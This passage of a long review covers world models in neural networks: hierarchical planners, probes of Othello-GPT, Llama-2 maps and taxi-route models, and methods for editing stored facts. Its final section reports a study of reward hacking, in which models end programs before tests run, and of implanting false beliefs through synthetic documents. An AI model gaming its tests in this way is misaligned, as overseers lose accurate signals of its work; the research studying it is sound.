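The levels describe the world differently, so a lower level has to translate its prediction before comparing it with the subgoal. For two levels, it minimises

‖E₂(ẑ₁) − g₂‖²

where ẑ₁ is the lower level's prediction, E₂ is the upper level's encoder and g₂ is the subgoal.

The largest improvement came in Visual AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze:

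| Levels | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18.0% |
| 2 | 39.3% |
| 3 | 73.3% |
| 4 | 63.3% |

The rise from 18% to 73% that Science and Technology Daily reports therefore compares one level with three in a single simulated maze. The drop at four levels is within the margin of error. In Push-T, where the planner pushes a T-shaped block into position, three levels did badly, probably because the recordings were short and upper levels need long ones to learn from.

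To find out why the levels helped, Zhang and colleagues planned with only the lowest level of the three-level maze model, but used the upper levels' descriptions to measure the distance to the goal. The success rate was at most 22.0%, so better distances alone explain little of the improvement. Three-level H-JEPA also completed nearly twice as many maze tasks as a version with the same time scales in which all levels shared one kind of description. Dividing the route into subgoals and giving each level its own description therefore seem to work best together.

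The researchers also trained small networks to recover facts from the states at each level. In the maze, the upper levels had lost much of the information about the robot's legs but kept the robot's position. In another environment, they lost the position of a dot that moved independently and sometimes jumped to a random place. Both results make sense, because leg positions and random jumps are hard to predict far ahead. In the two simulated manipulation tasks, where everything changed at roughly the same rate, the upper levels lost little information.

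The most predictable features of a scene are not always the ones that matter for planning. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on recordings of real robots in many different rooms, it learned to describe the room, which stays the same throughout a recording, and ignored the robot arm. Planning failed completely until they added a training penalty that made the model keep enough information to infer the robot's actions. Planning with two levels then worked better than planning with one, but they only compared the plans with recorded human demonstrations and did not run them on a robot.

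### Rival planners and bad subgoals

HWM, the planner in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, uses one latent space for all its levels. In tests on a real robot arm, given a single photograph of the goal, it picked up a cup and placed it correctly in 70% of attempts, while the same low-level model without a hierarchy never succeeded. Part of the difficulty is that the arm has to lift the cup first, which makes the scene look less like the photograph, so a planner that only tries to get closer to the goal gets stuck. HWM's failures were mostly near misses and errors in judging depth, which suggests that its coarse subgoals had lost details the lower level needed.

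Dual-WM, from Zhao and colleagues, addresses this loss by dropping the upper of its two levels, which have separate latent spaces, after a fixed number of rounds with subgoals. It then plans directly towards the goal at the lower level, because two states that look the same at the upper level may differ in ways that matter for finishing the task. On five simulated tasks with goals 100 steps away, it succeeded 69.5% of the time on average, compared with 61.4% when the best competing method is chosen separately for each task.

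A hierarchy can also make planning worse. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added an upper level to LeWorldModel, the single-level planner that H-JEPA builds on, without retraining the original model. They tested it on Push-T with goals 50 steps away:

| Planner | Success |
|---|---|
| Original, with one level | 52.7% |
| With an upper level | 38.7% |
| With subgoals taken from a successful recording | 73.3% |
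| With the upper level's search restricted to familiar macro-actions | 64.0% |

The lower level could often reach good subgoals, but the upper level chose bad ones. Its search exploited errors in the model by finding macro-actions that were predicted to end very close to the goal, closer than those from real recordings, even though the predicted halfway point was much less accurate. Keeping the search near macro-actions from the training data reduced the problem. The 64.0% result also required the planner to choose its subgoals once and keep to them, which worked less well for goals 75 steps away.

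Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, found a similar problem in H-JEPA models. On Push-T, the original search's plans had a much lower predicted distance from the goal than those from a network trained to propose plans, but they succeeded less often (42% versus 48%). Hierarchical planning was also slow, with search taking up to 97.7% of the running time. The proposal network made long tasks 9.6 to 18.8 times faster, but it was trained partly by imitating recorded actions, so it may propose few useful plans after an unfamiliar change.

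### The four test changes

A hierarchical model lets a planner compare alternative actions that differ at the upper level, such as leaving the kitchen through the hall or through the garden, without working out every footstep. It is much worse for comparing actions that differ only in detail. A gentle push and a hard push may both count as "push the ball to the doorway", even if only the hard one knocks the bucket over.

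**Move or remove an object.** Suppose a house has 10 rooms with 100 positions each, and someone removes a bucket blocking a doorway. The planner can restore one connection between two rooms, search the 10 rooms for a new route and then plan through the 100 positions in the current room, instead of searching all 1,000. It may still miss a new shortcut. In the model that Tomov and colleagues use, the planner considers only one connection between any two groups, so a second door between the kitchen and the hall would not change its plans.

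A small object can also make a plan fail. If a toy is on the kitchen floor and the robot has room to walk around it, the lower level can handle it alone. If the toy blocks the only way through and the upper level ignores toys, the robot will fail to reach its subgoal, look again and probably choose the same subgoal. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* suggests letting the lower level's results influence the choice of subgoals, which might prevent this.

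A hierarchy makes it harder to change a rule, because every level has its own dynamics model. If an engineer corrects the lowest level of H-JEPA for a slippery floor, the upper levels will still predict the old walking speed. The engineer would have to retrain them or use the lowest level to recalculate their predictions. As with the new locks, the old groups may also no longer work. A user can give H-JEPA a new goal by supplying another image, as with RoboJEPA, but in the maze its upper levels would be little help with a goal such as standing with one leg raised.

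An abstract state can leave details open. For example, "the ball is in the kitchen" covers every position in the kitchen. But the planner can express an absence or a generality only if one of its abstract states corresponds to it. If none corresponds to "every ball is in some bucket", the planner cannot represent that claim. H-JEPA also takes its goals as images, although Zhang and colleagues propose connecting its upper levels to language so that people can describe goals in words.

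## The formats found inside trained networks

The engineers who built H-JEPA designed it with several levels, each with its own states. Most neural networks have less of their structure specified in advance. A language model learns to predict the next word, and its designers don't specify a map of the world or a list of the people in a story. Researchers have to examine such a network's activations to find out what it represents.

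They also have to agree on what would count as a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, proposed criteria that an experiment can test. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that steers by camera. The living room is far too complicated to describe in full, but the robot's position on a floor plan is a simple description of the part that matters. The network contains a world model if a simple function g can compute that position from the activations:

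g(activations) = position on the floor plan

"Simple" often means linear, so that g only multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Without this restriction, g could be powerful enough to compute the result itself instead of extracting it from the activations.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. If the robot's input already included its coordinates, finding them in the activations would be no surprise. A world model therefore counts as learned only if no equally simple function can compute it from the input. It counts as emergent only if no equally simple function can compute it from the output, because a network trained to report the robot's position has to represent it. A world model is causal if the output depends on it, so changing the represented position should change where the robot goes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose systems to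 contain at most local world models, which work for only some kinds of input.

These criteria are narrower than the definition of a world model used so far, because they cover only the present state, not the effects of actions. A network could meet all of them without having a dynamics model. In the kitchen example, a network that met them would represent the bucket's position and use it, but might not be able to work out where the ball goes once the bucket is gone.

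### How probes work

The usual choice for g is a probe, a small function that researchers train to read a chosen fact from a network's activations. To build one, they run many inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer and label each case with the fact, such as the ball's position along a wall. They then fit the weights w in

predicted position = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, and test the probe on new inputs. If it predicts well, the information is present in a form that is easy to read.

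A probe's success does not establish that the network uses the information the probe decodes. One part of a network may represent a ball's position while the output depends only on another part. To check, researchers edit the activations and see whether the output changes. A probe can also succeed too easily, because a probe trained on a vector of several thousand activations has several thousand adjustable weights. A common safeguard is to train the same probe on a network with random weights and compare the results.

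A successful probe is also weak evidence about format. Suppose one network stores a ball's position as a single number, and another stores a picture of a bright ball on a dark floor. A linear probe can read the number directly, and it can compute the position from the picture by multiplying each pixel's brightness by that pixel's position and adding the results. The probe succeeds on both networks, even though moving the ball means changing one number in the first and many pixels in the second.

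### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw each game only as a list of squares, such as A4, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its first choice of move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorised games can't explain this. The researchers trained another copy without games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

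Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the error rate of about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can compute nonlinear functions, were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the network's best layer. They concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

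Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) examined the same trained network in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They found that it represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black or white, which the probes had been trained to predict. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white.

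A little arithmetic shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", then +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. The colour of a disc, with +1 for black, is

colour = owner × turn

A linear probe can add these two numbers but can't multiply them, so it can't recover the colour even if it reads both perfectly. The representation had looked nonlinear because the researchers described the board differently from how the network encoded it.

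Both teams also edited the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until their probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. Over 1,000 cases, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if the edit had not changed the predictions. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a vector for "mine" or "yours" at each layer. They could also empty a square, with 0.02 errors on average.

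In another 1,000 edits, Li and colleagues produced boards that can't occur in legal play, and the network averaged only 0.06 errors. It had never been trained on a game that reached these boards, so it could not have memorised which moves they allow. The network must therefore represent each square's contents separately, so that someone can change one square without changing the others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found that seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board layout when trained on Othello and represented it in similar ways.

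### A bag of heuristics

Othello-GPT has to work out the current board from the whole list of moves in a few steps. It can't store the board and update it after every move, as a programmer would, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

Researchers who traced this calculation in 2024 found many small rules that each apply to one part of the board. One neuron becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule makes mistakes, which later layers usually correct. Other neurons recognise patterns that make a particular move legal. Othello has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three layers recognise about three quarters of them almost perfectly. The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also contains a general method, but their best guess was that it uses a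 "bag of heuristics".

The network doesn't always use the whole board to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it often computes the legal moves before the layer where the whole board becomes readable. Near the end, most empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. But editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions correctly late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and a shortcut.

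The heuristics and the edits are compatible, because the heuristics concern how the network computes the board and the edits concern how it uses the result. Together, they suggest that some changes would be much easier than others. Someone can replace a disc by adding a vector. To remove diagonal captures from the game, they would probably have to find and alter hundreds of separate heuristics in Othello-GPT, whereas in an ordinary Othello program they would only have to delete the diagonal directions from one list.

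A network that represents the board also won't necessarily use that representation to learn something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving every board a random label of 0 or 1, training networks on a few labelled games and having them label others. If a network bases its answers on the board, it should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board. A transformer, the type of network used in language models, scored 0.703 out of 1 on this measure after training on Othello, and 0.708 without that training. Training on Othello lowered its score for telling different boards apart from 0.843 to 0.624.

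Vafa and colleagues found that networks tended to treat two different boards alike when both allowed the same next moves. The same merging can happen in MuZero's states. Othello-GPT was trained to predict legal moves, a target that doesn't reward some of the distinctions needed for a task such as counting black discs.

### Coordinates in language models

A game has a known board to look for, but a language model trained on ordinary text could represent almost anything. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map in Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They entered the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They scored the predictions by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account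 for. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the results on new names were:

| Names | Fact predicted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Places around the world | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | Year of death | 0.835 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones. Larger models had more accurate maps than smaller ones, so current models may well have better maps than Llama-2 did.

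However, a probe could draw such a map even if the model stored no coordinates. Suppose the model has one number for whether a place is in France and another for whether it is in Japan. The probe can learn to multiply the first by France's latitude and the second by Japan's, then add the results. It would then put every French town in the middle of France, and the shape of the map would come from the probe's training labels.

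Gurnee and Tegmark tested this explanation by leaving out one country at a time when they trained the probe. For each town, they measured the share of places whose predicted locations were closer to the town's true location than the town's own predicted location was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for countries the probe had not been trained on. The probe generally put those countries in the right direction relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents more than country membership. When they left out one borough of New York at a time, the error was 0.433, close to random guessing.

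The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a correlation with location is not a model of location. The probe had put dozens of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. He also pointed out that much simpler methods had extracted rough geography from text as early as 2009, which is possible because sentences about Texas, for example, often mention both Dallas and Austin. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly note that counts of which words appear together already contain a rough linear map, so it would take more work to show that the language model "learned" its map in their sense of the word.

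Marcus quotes a test from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. If the probe puts a city in the Atlantic, ask the model how far that city is from one the probe placed correctly. A model that uses the map should give the wrong distance. Davis bet that the model would give the right one. This is a good test of whether the model uses the map, although a model could pass or fail it for other reasons. The probe may have misread a correct position, or the model may have memorised the distance as a separate fact.

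Davis also objected, less convincingly, that the map treats longitude as a line from −180 to 180 degrees, without joining the ends. Fiji and Samoa are about 10 degrees apart across the Pacific, but about 350 degrees apart on such a line. But Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to predict longitude on this scale, so the flat shape comes from the probe, and the model might represent a globe.

Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that Llama-2 uses its representation of time. Fixing the activity of one neuron correlated with release dates changed the decade in which the model placed a famous song, film and book. This result meets the causal criterion for one kind of answer. An equivalent test of the map would change a city's represented position and check whether the model's answers about distances and neighbours changed.

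### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Predicting valid steps can be easy even without a good world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns, each holding up to 1,000 discs. A program that picks columns at random represents nothing about the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

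They then trained transformers on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 stretches of street. Each input gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. They trained one network on shortest routes, one on routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and one on random walks. All three did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was possible, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

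Two further tests checked whether the networks treated places consistently. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible after both. If they lead to different places, some continuations should be possible after only one of them. A perfect map would score 1 on every measure:

| Training routes | Probe for current intersection | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart |
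|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Altered distances | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the routes that the random-walk network generated. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. They then added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map from those routes was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't explain the impossible streets.

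The faults mattered when a driver left the planned route. The researchers kept all the streets open, but at each turn they had a 1% chance of replacing the network's choice with another possible turn. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, or to 66% when the replacement was the turn to which the network gave the lowest probability. Training routes averaged just under 40 turns, so about a third of routes of that length would include at least one detour. The drop of 30 percentage points therefore suggests that the network seldom recovered from one.

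The network trained on random walks was much more robust. It still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half the turns could be replaced at random. It had trained on far more data, but its training routes also wandered and doubled back, so detours differed less from what it had trained on. Othello networks show the same pattern. The network trained on random games passed both consistency tests and kept playing legally after forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed. Games between good players leave out most possible positions, just as short routes leave out most ways to reach an intersection.

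In the same study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle it was given but scored only 0.21 when different clues led to the same set of possible arrangements. This is evidence that a model can answer correctly despite having an inconsistent state. It is weaker evidence of how current language models perform, because GPT-4 is several generations old.

### Orbits without Newton's law

On a street map, both the state and the rule are simple. Planetary motion has a rule that a network could miss while still predicting well. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two bodies:

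F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Someone can also use this rule to predict what would happen if a passing star changed a planet's path.

In their 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. After similar training on 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best matched its predictions in each of five samples. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One of them was

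F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't include distance at all.

These formulas aren't good evidence that the network stores five laws of gravity, because a search for a formula will return something strange when the predictions are bad. The positions alone may also have been too little information to predict the force, which depends on the planet's mass, because a planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on that mass. That would be a problem of content, like the masses missing from the printed chart of the planets. But missing masses wouldn't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

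In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that the input format was part of the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins therefore started out as unrelated as any other two, and the network learned only roughly which ones were close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit appeared in the network's representation as four blurry clusters. A network that represents positions this poorly can't calculate distances well, let alone forces.

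Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, with some random noise during training so that the networks would learn to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could use. Two are enough to predict the next one by Newton's method:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
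|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented the ellipse more precisely, as Kepler did, when it had a long history, and it represented the force when it had a short one. Its predictions were more accurate with the long history because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

If an intervention knocked a planet onto a new orbit, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would combine points from the old and new orbits. A network that computes the force from two positions would need only two positions after the knock. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to do better in such unfamiliar cases, but they did not test this. They also probed their networks without editing the internal states. Every simulated sun had the same mass, so the networks never had to infer how strongly a particular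 sun pulls.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The taxi and orbit networks only predicted sequences. An agent trained to act may need to represent future events even if nobody gives it a dynamics model. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner can't come out, so planning ahead helps. The agent was model-free, meaning it learned which actions lead to reward without a separate component for predicting their effects.

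Bush and colleagues trained probes to read facts relevant to planning from the agent's activations. They then followed how a plan formed inside the agent, and edited the activations to check that the plan affected what it did. The agent's planning strongly resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal, along several paths at once. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the agent began to solve more puzzles when given extra time to compute before moving, which is another sign of planning.

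The edits give this result the causal support that the map in Llama-2 lacks. But a plan represents what the agent will do, while a world model predicts what would happen if it did something else. To plan well, the agent must have learned something about how boxes move, but that knowledge may be in the weights that revise the plan, with no separate description of the rules to edit.

### What a general agent must contain

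In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved mathematically that any agent must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if its chance of success never falls too far below the best possible across a sufficiently varied set of goals.

An agent's choices can reveal its predictions. In a simplified example, a robot will push a ball ten times and must first choose whether to aim for the ball to reach the hall in at least k of the pushes or in fewer than k. Suppose it always picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it chooses "at least" for k = 7 and "fewer than" for k = 8, then each push must work between about 65% and 74% of the time. More pushes would narrow the range. By offering enough choices of this kind, a researcher could recover the probability of every result of every action without looking inside the robot.

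The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent can observe the complete state of the environment, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action.
- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A kitchen with breakable glasses doesn't meet this condition, because a broken glass stays broken.
- The agent always takes the same action for the same goal in the same circumstances.
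- It can pursue goals that take many steps.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, agents that sometimes act at random, and less general agents. A model recovered from an agent that sometimes acts at random is less accurate.

The theorem concerns what an agent has learned and leaves the format open. An agent could, for example, have an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal in every state. A researcher could recover the same probabilities from this table as from an agent that plans with a graph, so the two are informationally equivalent in Larkin and Simon's sense, at least for these probabilities. But, as with the successor representation, locking a door makes many entries in the table wrong, while it removes only one connection from the graph.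 An agent could therefore satisfy the theorem and still be unable to work out the consequences of a change.

No real agent could store such a table for a large environment, because there are too many goals. This is a good reason to expect capable agents to use a more compact format, but it depends on limits on memory and training, which the theorem does not assume. Many compact formats could also fit within those limits. For example, the heuristics in Othello-GPT are far smaller than a table of all possible games, but they are not a general rule.

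### Pictures, symbols or maps

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define a format by the transformations it allows. By that standard, "picture" is a poor description of most of the states in these studies. Othello-GPT represents what is on each square, but nobody has shown that it can shift or rotate the board as an image. Li and colleagues plotted the vectors their probes used for the 64 squares, and neighbouring squares tended to sit near each other, forming a rough grid. However, a network with random weights produced a jumbled version of the same grid, so the plot is weak evidence that Othello-GPT uses a spatial layout.

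The word "symbol" fits Othello-GPT's representation of the board better than it fits the model's rules. Each square works like a variable with three possible values, and someone can change one square without affecting the rest. But the neuron for A4 works only at A4, whereas a symbolic rule with variables could apply to any square.

Language models have more general mechanisms. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) discusses evidence that they can bind variables, which means keeping track of which value fills which role. In "the ball is in the bucket", the ball fills the role of the thing inside. In a symbolic program, that role stays the same if a key replaces the ball. Millière calls the networks' version "fuzzy" because their roles and values are only partly independent. An edit meant to replace the ball might therefore also disturb the relation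 between the ball and the bucket.

Researchers can plot the coordinates that probes read from Llama-2 as a map, but the probes don't show whether moving a place in the model would also update its distances to other places, as it does on a real map. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and represents each place as a mixture of the nearest ones. If so, moving a city would require changing its whole mixture, and pushing it along the probe's direction for longitude might not be enough.

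## Editing a trained network's internal model

Shifting a network's representation of a city along a direction found by a probe would be an internal edit. Engineers use such edits to correct outdated facts, and researchers use them to test what a network represents. The edit changes only some of the network's numbers. The network must compute any further consequences from the new numbers, so those consequences depend on the format in which it stores what it has learned.

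### Adding a direction

To make a small language model write that Sundar Pichai works for Apple, Andreas and colleagues started from a linear probe that reads statements about a person from the activations at that person's name. The probe contains a matrix M that converts a statement into a direction among the activations. They subtracted the direction for the old fact and added the one for the new fact:

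new activation = old activation − M(works for Google) + M(works for Apple)

The rest of the network then ran as usual and produced text about Pichai's job at Apple. When the prompt simply stated that Pichai works for Apple, the model still called him the chief executive of Google.

The method works best if the activation is roughly a sum, with one term for each fact about the person, and if later layers respond to each term in the same way regardless of the others. The model met these conditions only partly. In one text, Pichai became a vice president at Apple, although the edit was not meant to change his rank. When the team edited "fork" so that forks are for chopping wood, the probe also gave higher scores to having a handle and being dangerous. Both properties fit an axe, but Andreas recalled that the score for a property of trees rose too, apparently because wood and trees occur together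 in text.

When asked who runs Google, the edited model still outputs "Pichai" because the question doesn't contain his name, so the edited activation is never used. By contrast, replacing an equation in a structural causal model changes everything computed from it.

Someone could also edit the activation at "Google", but adding a direction may not work there. Andreas and colleagues tried to approximate the model's calculation for each type of fact with a single matrix. This worked well for comparative forms of adjectives but badly for heads of companies, even though the model could name many of them.

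### Swapping activations between two runs

Researchers can also run a network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and let the network continue from the mixture. Andreas and colleagues did this with instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers. One text ended with the first beaker empty, and the other with the second beaker empty. The team took each beaker's activations from the text that left it empty and combined them. The model produced instructions that made sense for two empty beakers much more often than instructions that fitted either original text.

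A swap like this works only if each object has its own place in the activations. The model had such places, since a probe read a beaker's final contents best from the activations for the sentence that first described that beaker, even when the beaker was emptied in a later sentence.

Copied activations come from a real run, so the network can normally use them. They may still be inconsistent with the rest of the run they are copied into, because the swap replaces one object's state without updating the objects that interacted with it. Suppose that in one text, two units of green liquid are poured from the first beaker into the second, and in another text, both beakers stay as they were. Copying only the first beaker's activations from the pouring run into the other run makes two units of liquid disappear, because the second beaker's state doesn't include the liquid poured into it.

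### Changing a stored fact

Edits to activations affect only the current input. To change a fact for good, engineers change the weights. Two well-known methods, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), treat some of a language model's layers as a memory that returns a value when it receives a key. The key k is a pattern of activations for a subject such as Pichai, and the layer's weights W turn it into the value Wk, which contributes facts about Pichai to the output. To store a new value v*, an editor can use this update:

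W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new weights return exactly v* for the key k. For any other key q, the value changes by

(v* − Wk) × (kᵀq) / (kᵀk)

Suppose all keys have length 1. If the overlap kᵀq between Pichai's key and another subject's key is 0.3, the other subject's value receives 30% of the change. If the overlap is 0, that value stays the same. When Pichai leaves Google, Google's value needs a different change from the one that moves Pichai to Apple, but it receives a share of Pichai's change if their keys overlap. Facts that should stay the same also receive part of the change if their keys overlap with Pichai's. The actual methods measure overlap in a more refined way but have the same difficulty.

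A newer method, AlphaEdit, restricts the update so that a chosen set of keys keep their old values. This protects existing facts but doesn't update facts that depend on the edited one. Those would change only if the network worked them out from the edited fact each time someone asked, as a reader works out distances from a floor plan. If the network has stored a dependent fact separately, the editor has to find and change that too.

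### Ripple effects

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a test of whether other facts change as they should after an edit. In one example, the edit adds Nicholas Carminowe as a brother of the musician Prince. The model should then also name Prince as a sibling of Nicholas, and include Nicholas among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer to who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

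ROME, MEMIT and an older method scored only 38 to 66 out of 100 on average, even though the scores included only successful edits and questions whose original answers the model had known. The methods did well when a question used another name for the same person. They did much worse on the logical consequences of an edit, especially for famous people, about whom a model has more connected facts. On the model GPT-J, ROME's accuracy on these consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

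Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of ROME's failures on each of three models and found that the model still gave the old answer in only 20.5% to 27% of them. In the rest, it gave a different wrong answer, produced unrelated text or did not answer. In most failures, then, the edit had disturbed the related facts without correcting them.

Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact, without changing the weights, gave the best results. With the language model LLaMA, this scored 29 points higher than ROME. The prompt is an instruction to simulate an intervention, so LLaMA could often work out consequences that editing its weights did not produce.

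Two years later, composition was still a weak point. *SUIT*, a method for limiting side effects, was tested against AlphaEdit and MEMIT on 100 edits about popular subjects.

*SUIT* (2025) reports that all three methods scored zero on questions that describe the edited person without naming them, such as the one about the founder of Paisley Park Records.

Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in *PropMEND*, found that some RippleEdits scores are flattering, because the text of the edit already contains the answers to 31.9% of the questions. They separated those questions from the rest and tested a model with one billion parameters:

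| Method | Answer appears in the edit | Answer does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |
| Ordinary training on the new fact | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |

Ordinary training taught the model to repeat the new fact but not to use it. PropMEND adds a second network that adjusts each weight update, and trains this network on examples of edits and their consequences. Some errors remain because the model lacks other facts it needs. For example, if it doesn't know a politician's siblings, it can't name the siblings of the new prime minister. A second set of questions therefore used well-known countries, people and other subjects. With PropMEND, the model answered 64.0% of these correctly when the second network had trained on the same subjects and relations, but only 17.7% in the hardest test,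 which used new subjects and relations. The second network had mostly learned to handle the types of consequence in its training examples.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five editing methods on GPT-J in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*. On average, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same also changed. These unwanted changes were more common among facts whose keys were close to the edited fact's key, as one would expect from the formula for overlapping keys.

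Their method plans the new values of related facts together and rejects edits that look likely to fail. On a Llama 3 model, it reached 72.1% accuracy on logical consequences, compared with 63.1% for the best rival method, and 72.4% on facts that should stay the same, compared with 58.7%. But the method first uses logical rules to list which related facts to change and which to protect. The rival methods received the same lists. The lists make the edits more useful, but generating them resembles writing out the effects and non-effects of an action by hand.

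### Training on documents

Another approach is to train a model on many documents from a world in which the new fact is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this with 24 false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they wrote a detailed description of the imagined world and had a language model turn it into 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages.

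The trained model used the false temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The researchers also tested whether the false temperature affected estimates such as a bakery's maintenance budget. The model kept to most of the new claims when another model argued against them. AlphaEdit did badly on these tests, even though the researchers had split each description into many single facts for it to edit. Putting the claim in the prompt worked well for indirect questions, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged.

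The documents state some implications of each claim, so the tests don't show that the model worked out every consequence itself. Training also failed to make the model treat the most implausible claims consistently as true. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

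That example also shows why an edit needs more than one sentence. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, the length of the year might change, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues had to specify which in their descriptions.

A model can also pass tests of this kind while older associations continue to affect what it learns. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before the tests run. Models that learn to do this can start behaving badly in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. The model then expressed this view in answers to direct questions, in related tasks and in debates.

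Researchers next used reinforcement learning to teach the model that had seen the documents to hack. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not seen the documents. This suggests that the documents had not replaced the association between hacking and bad behaviour, because the model should then have behaved well elsewhere. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable prevented the wider bad behaviour.

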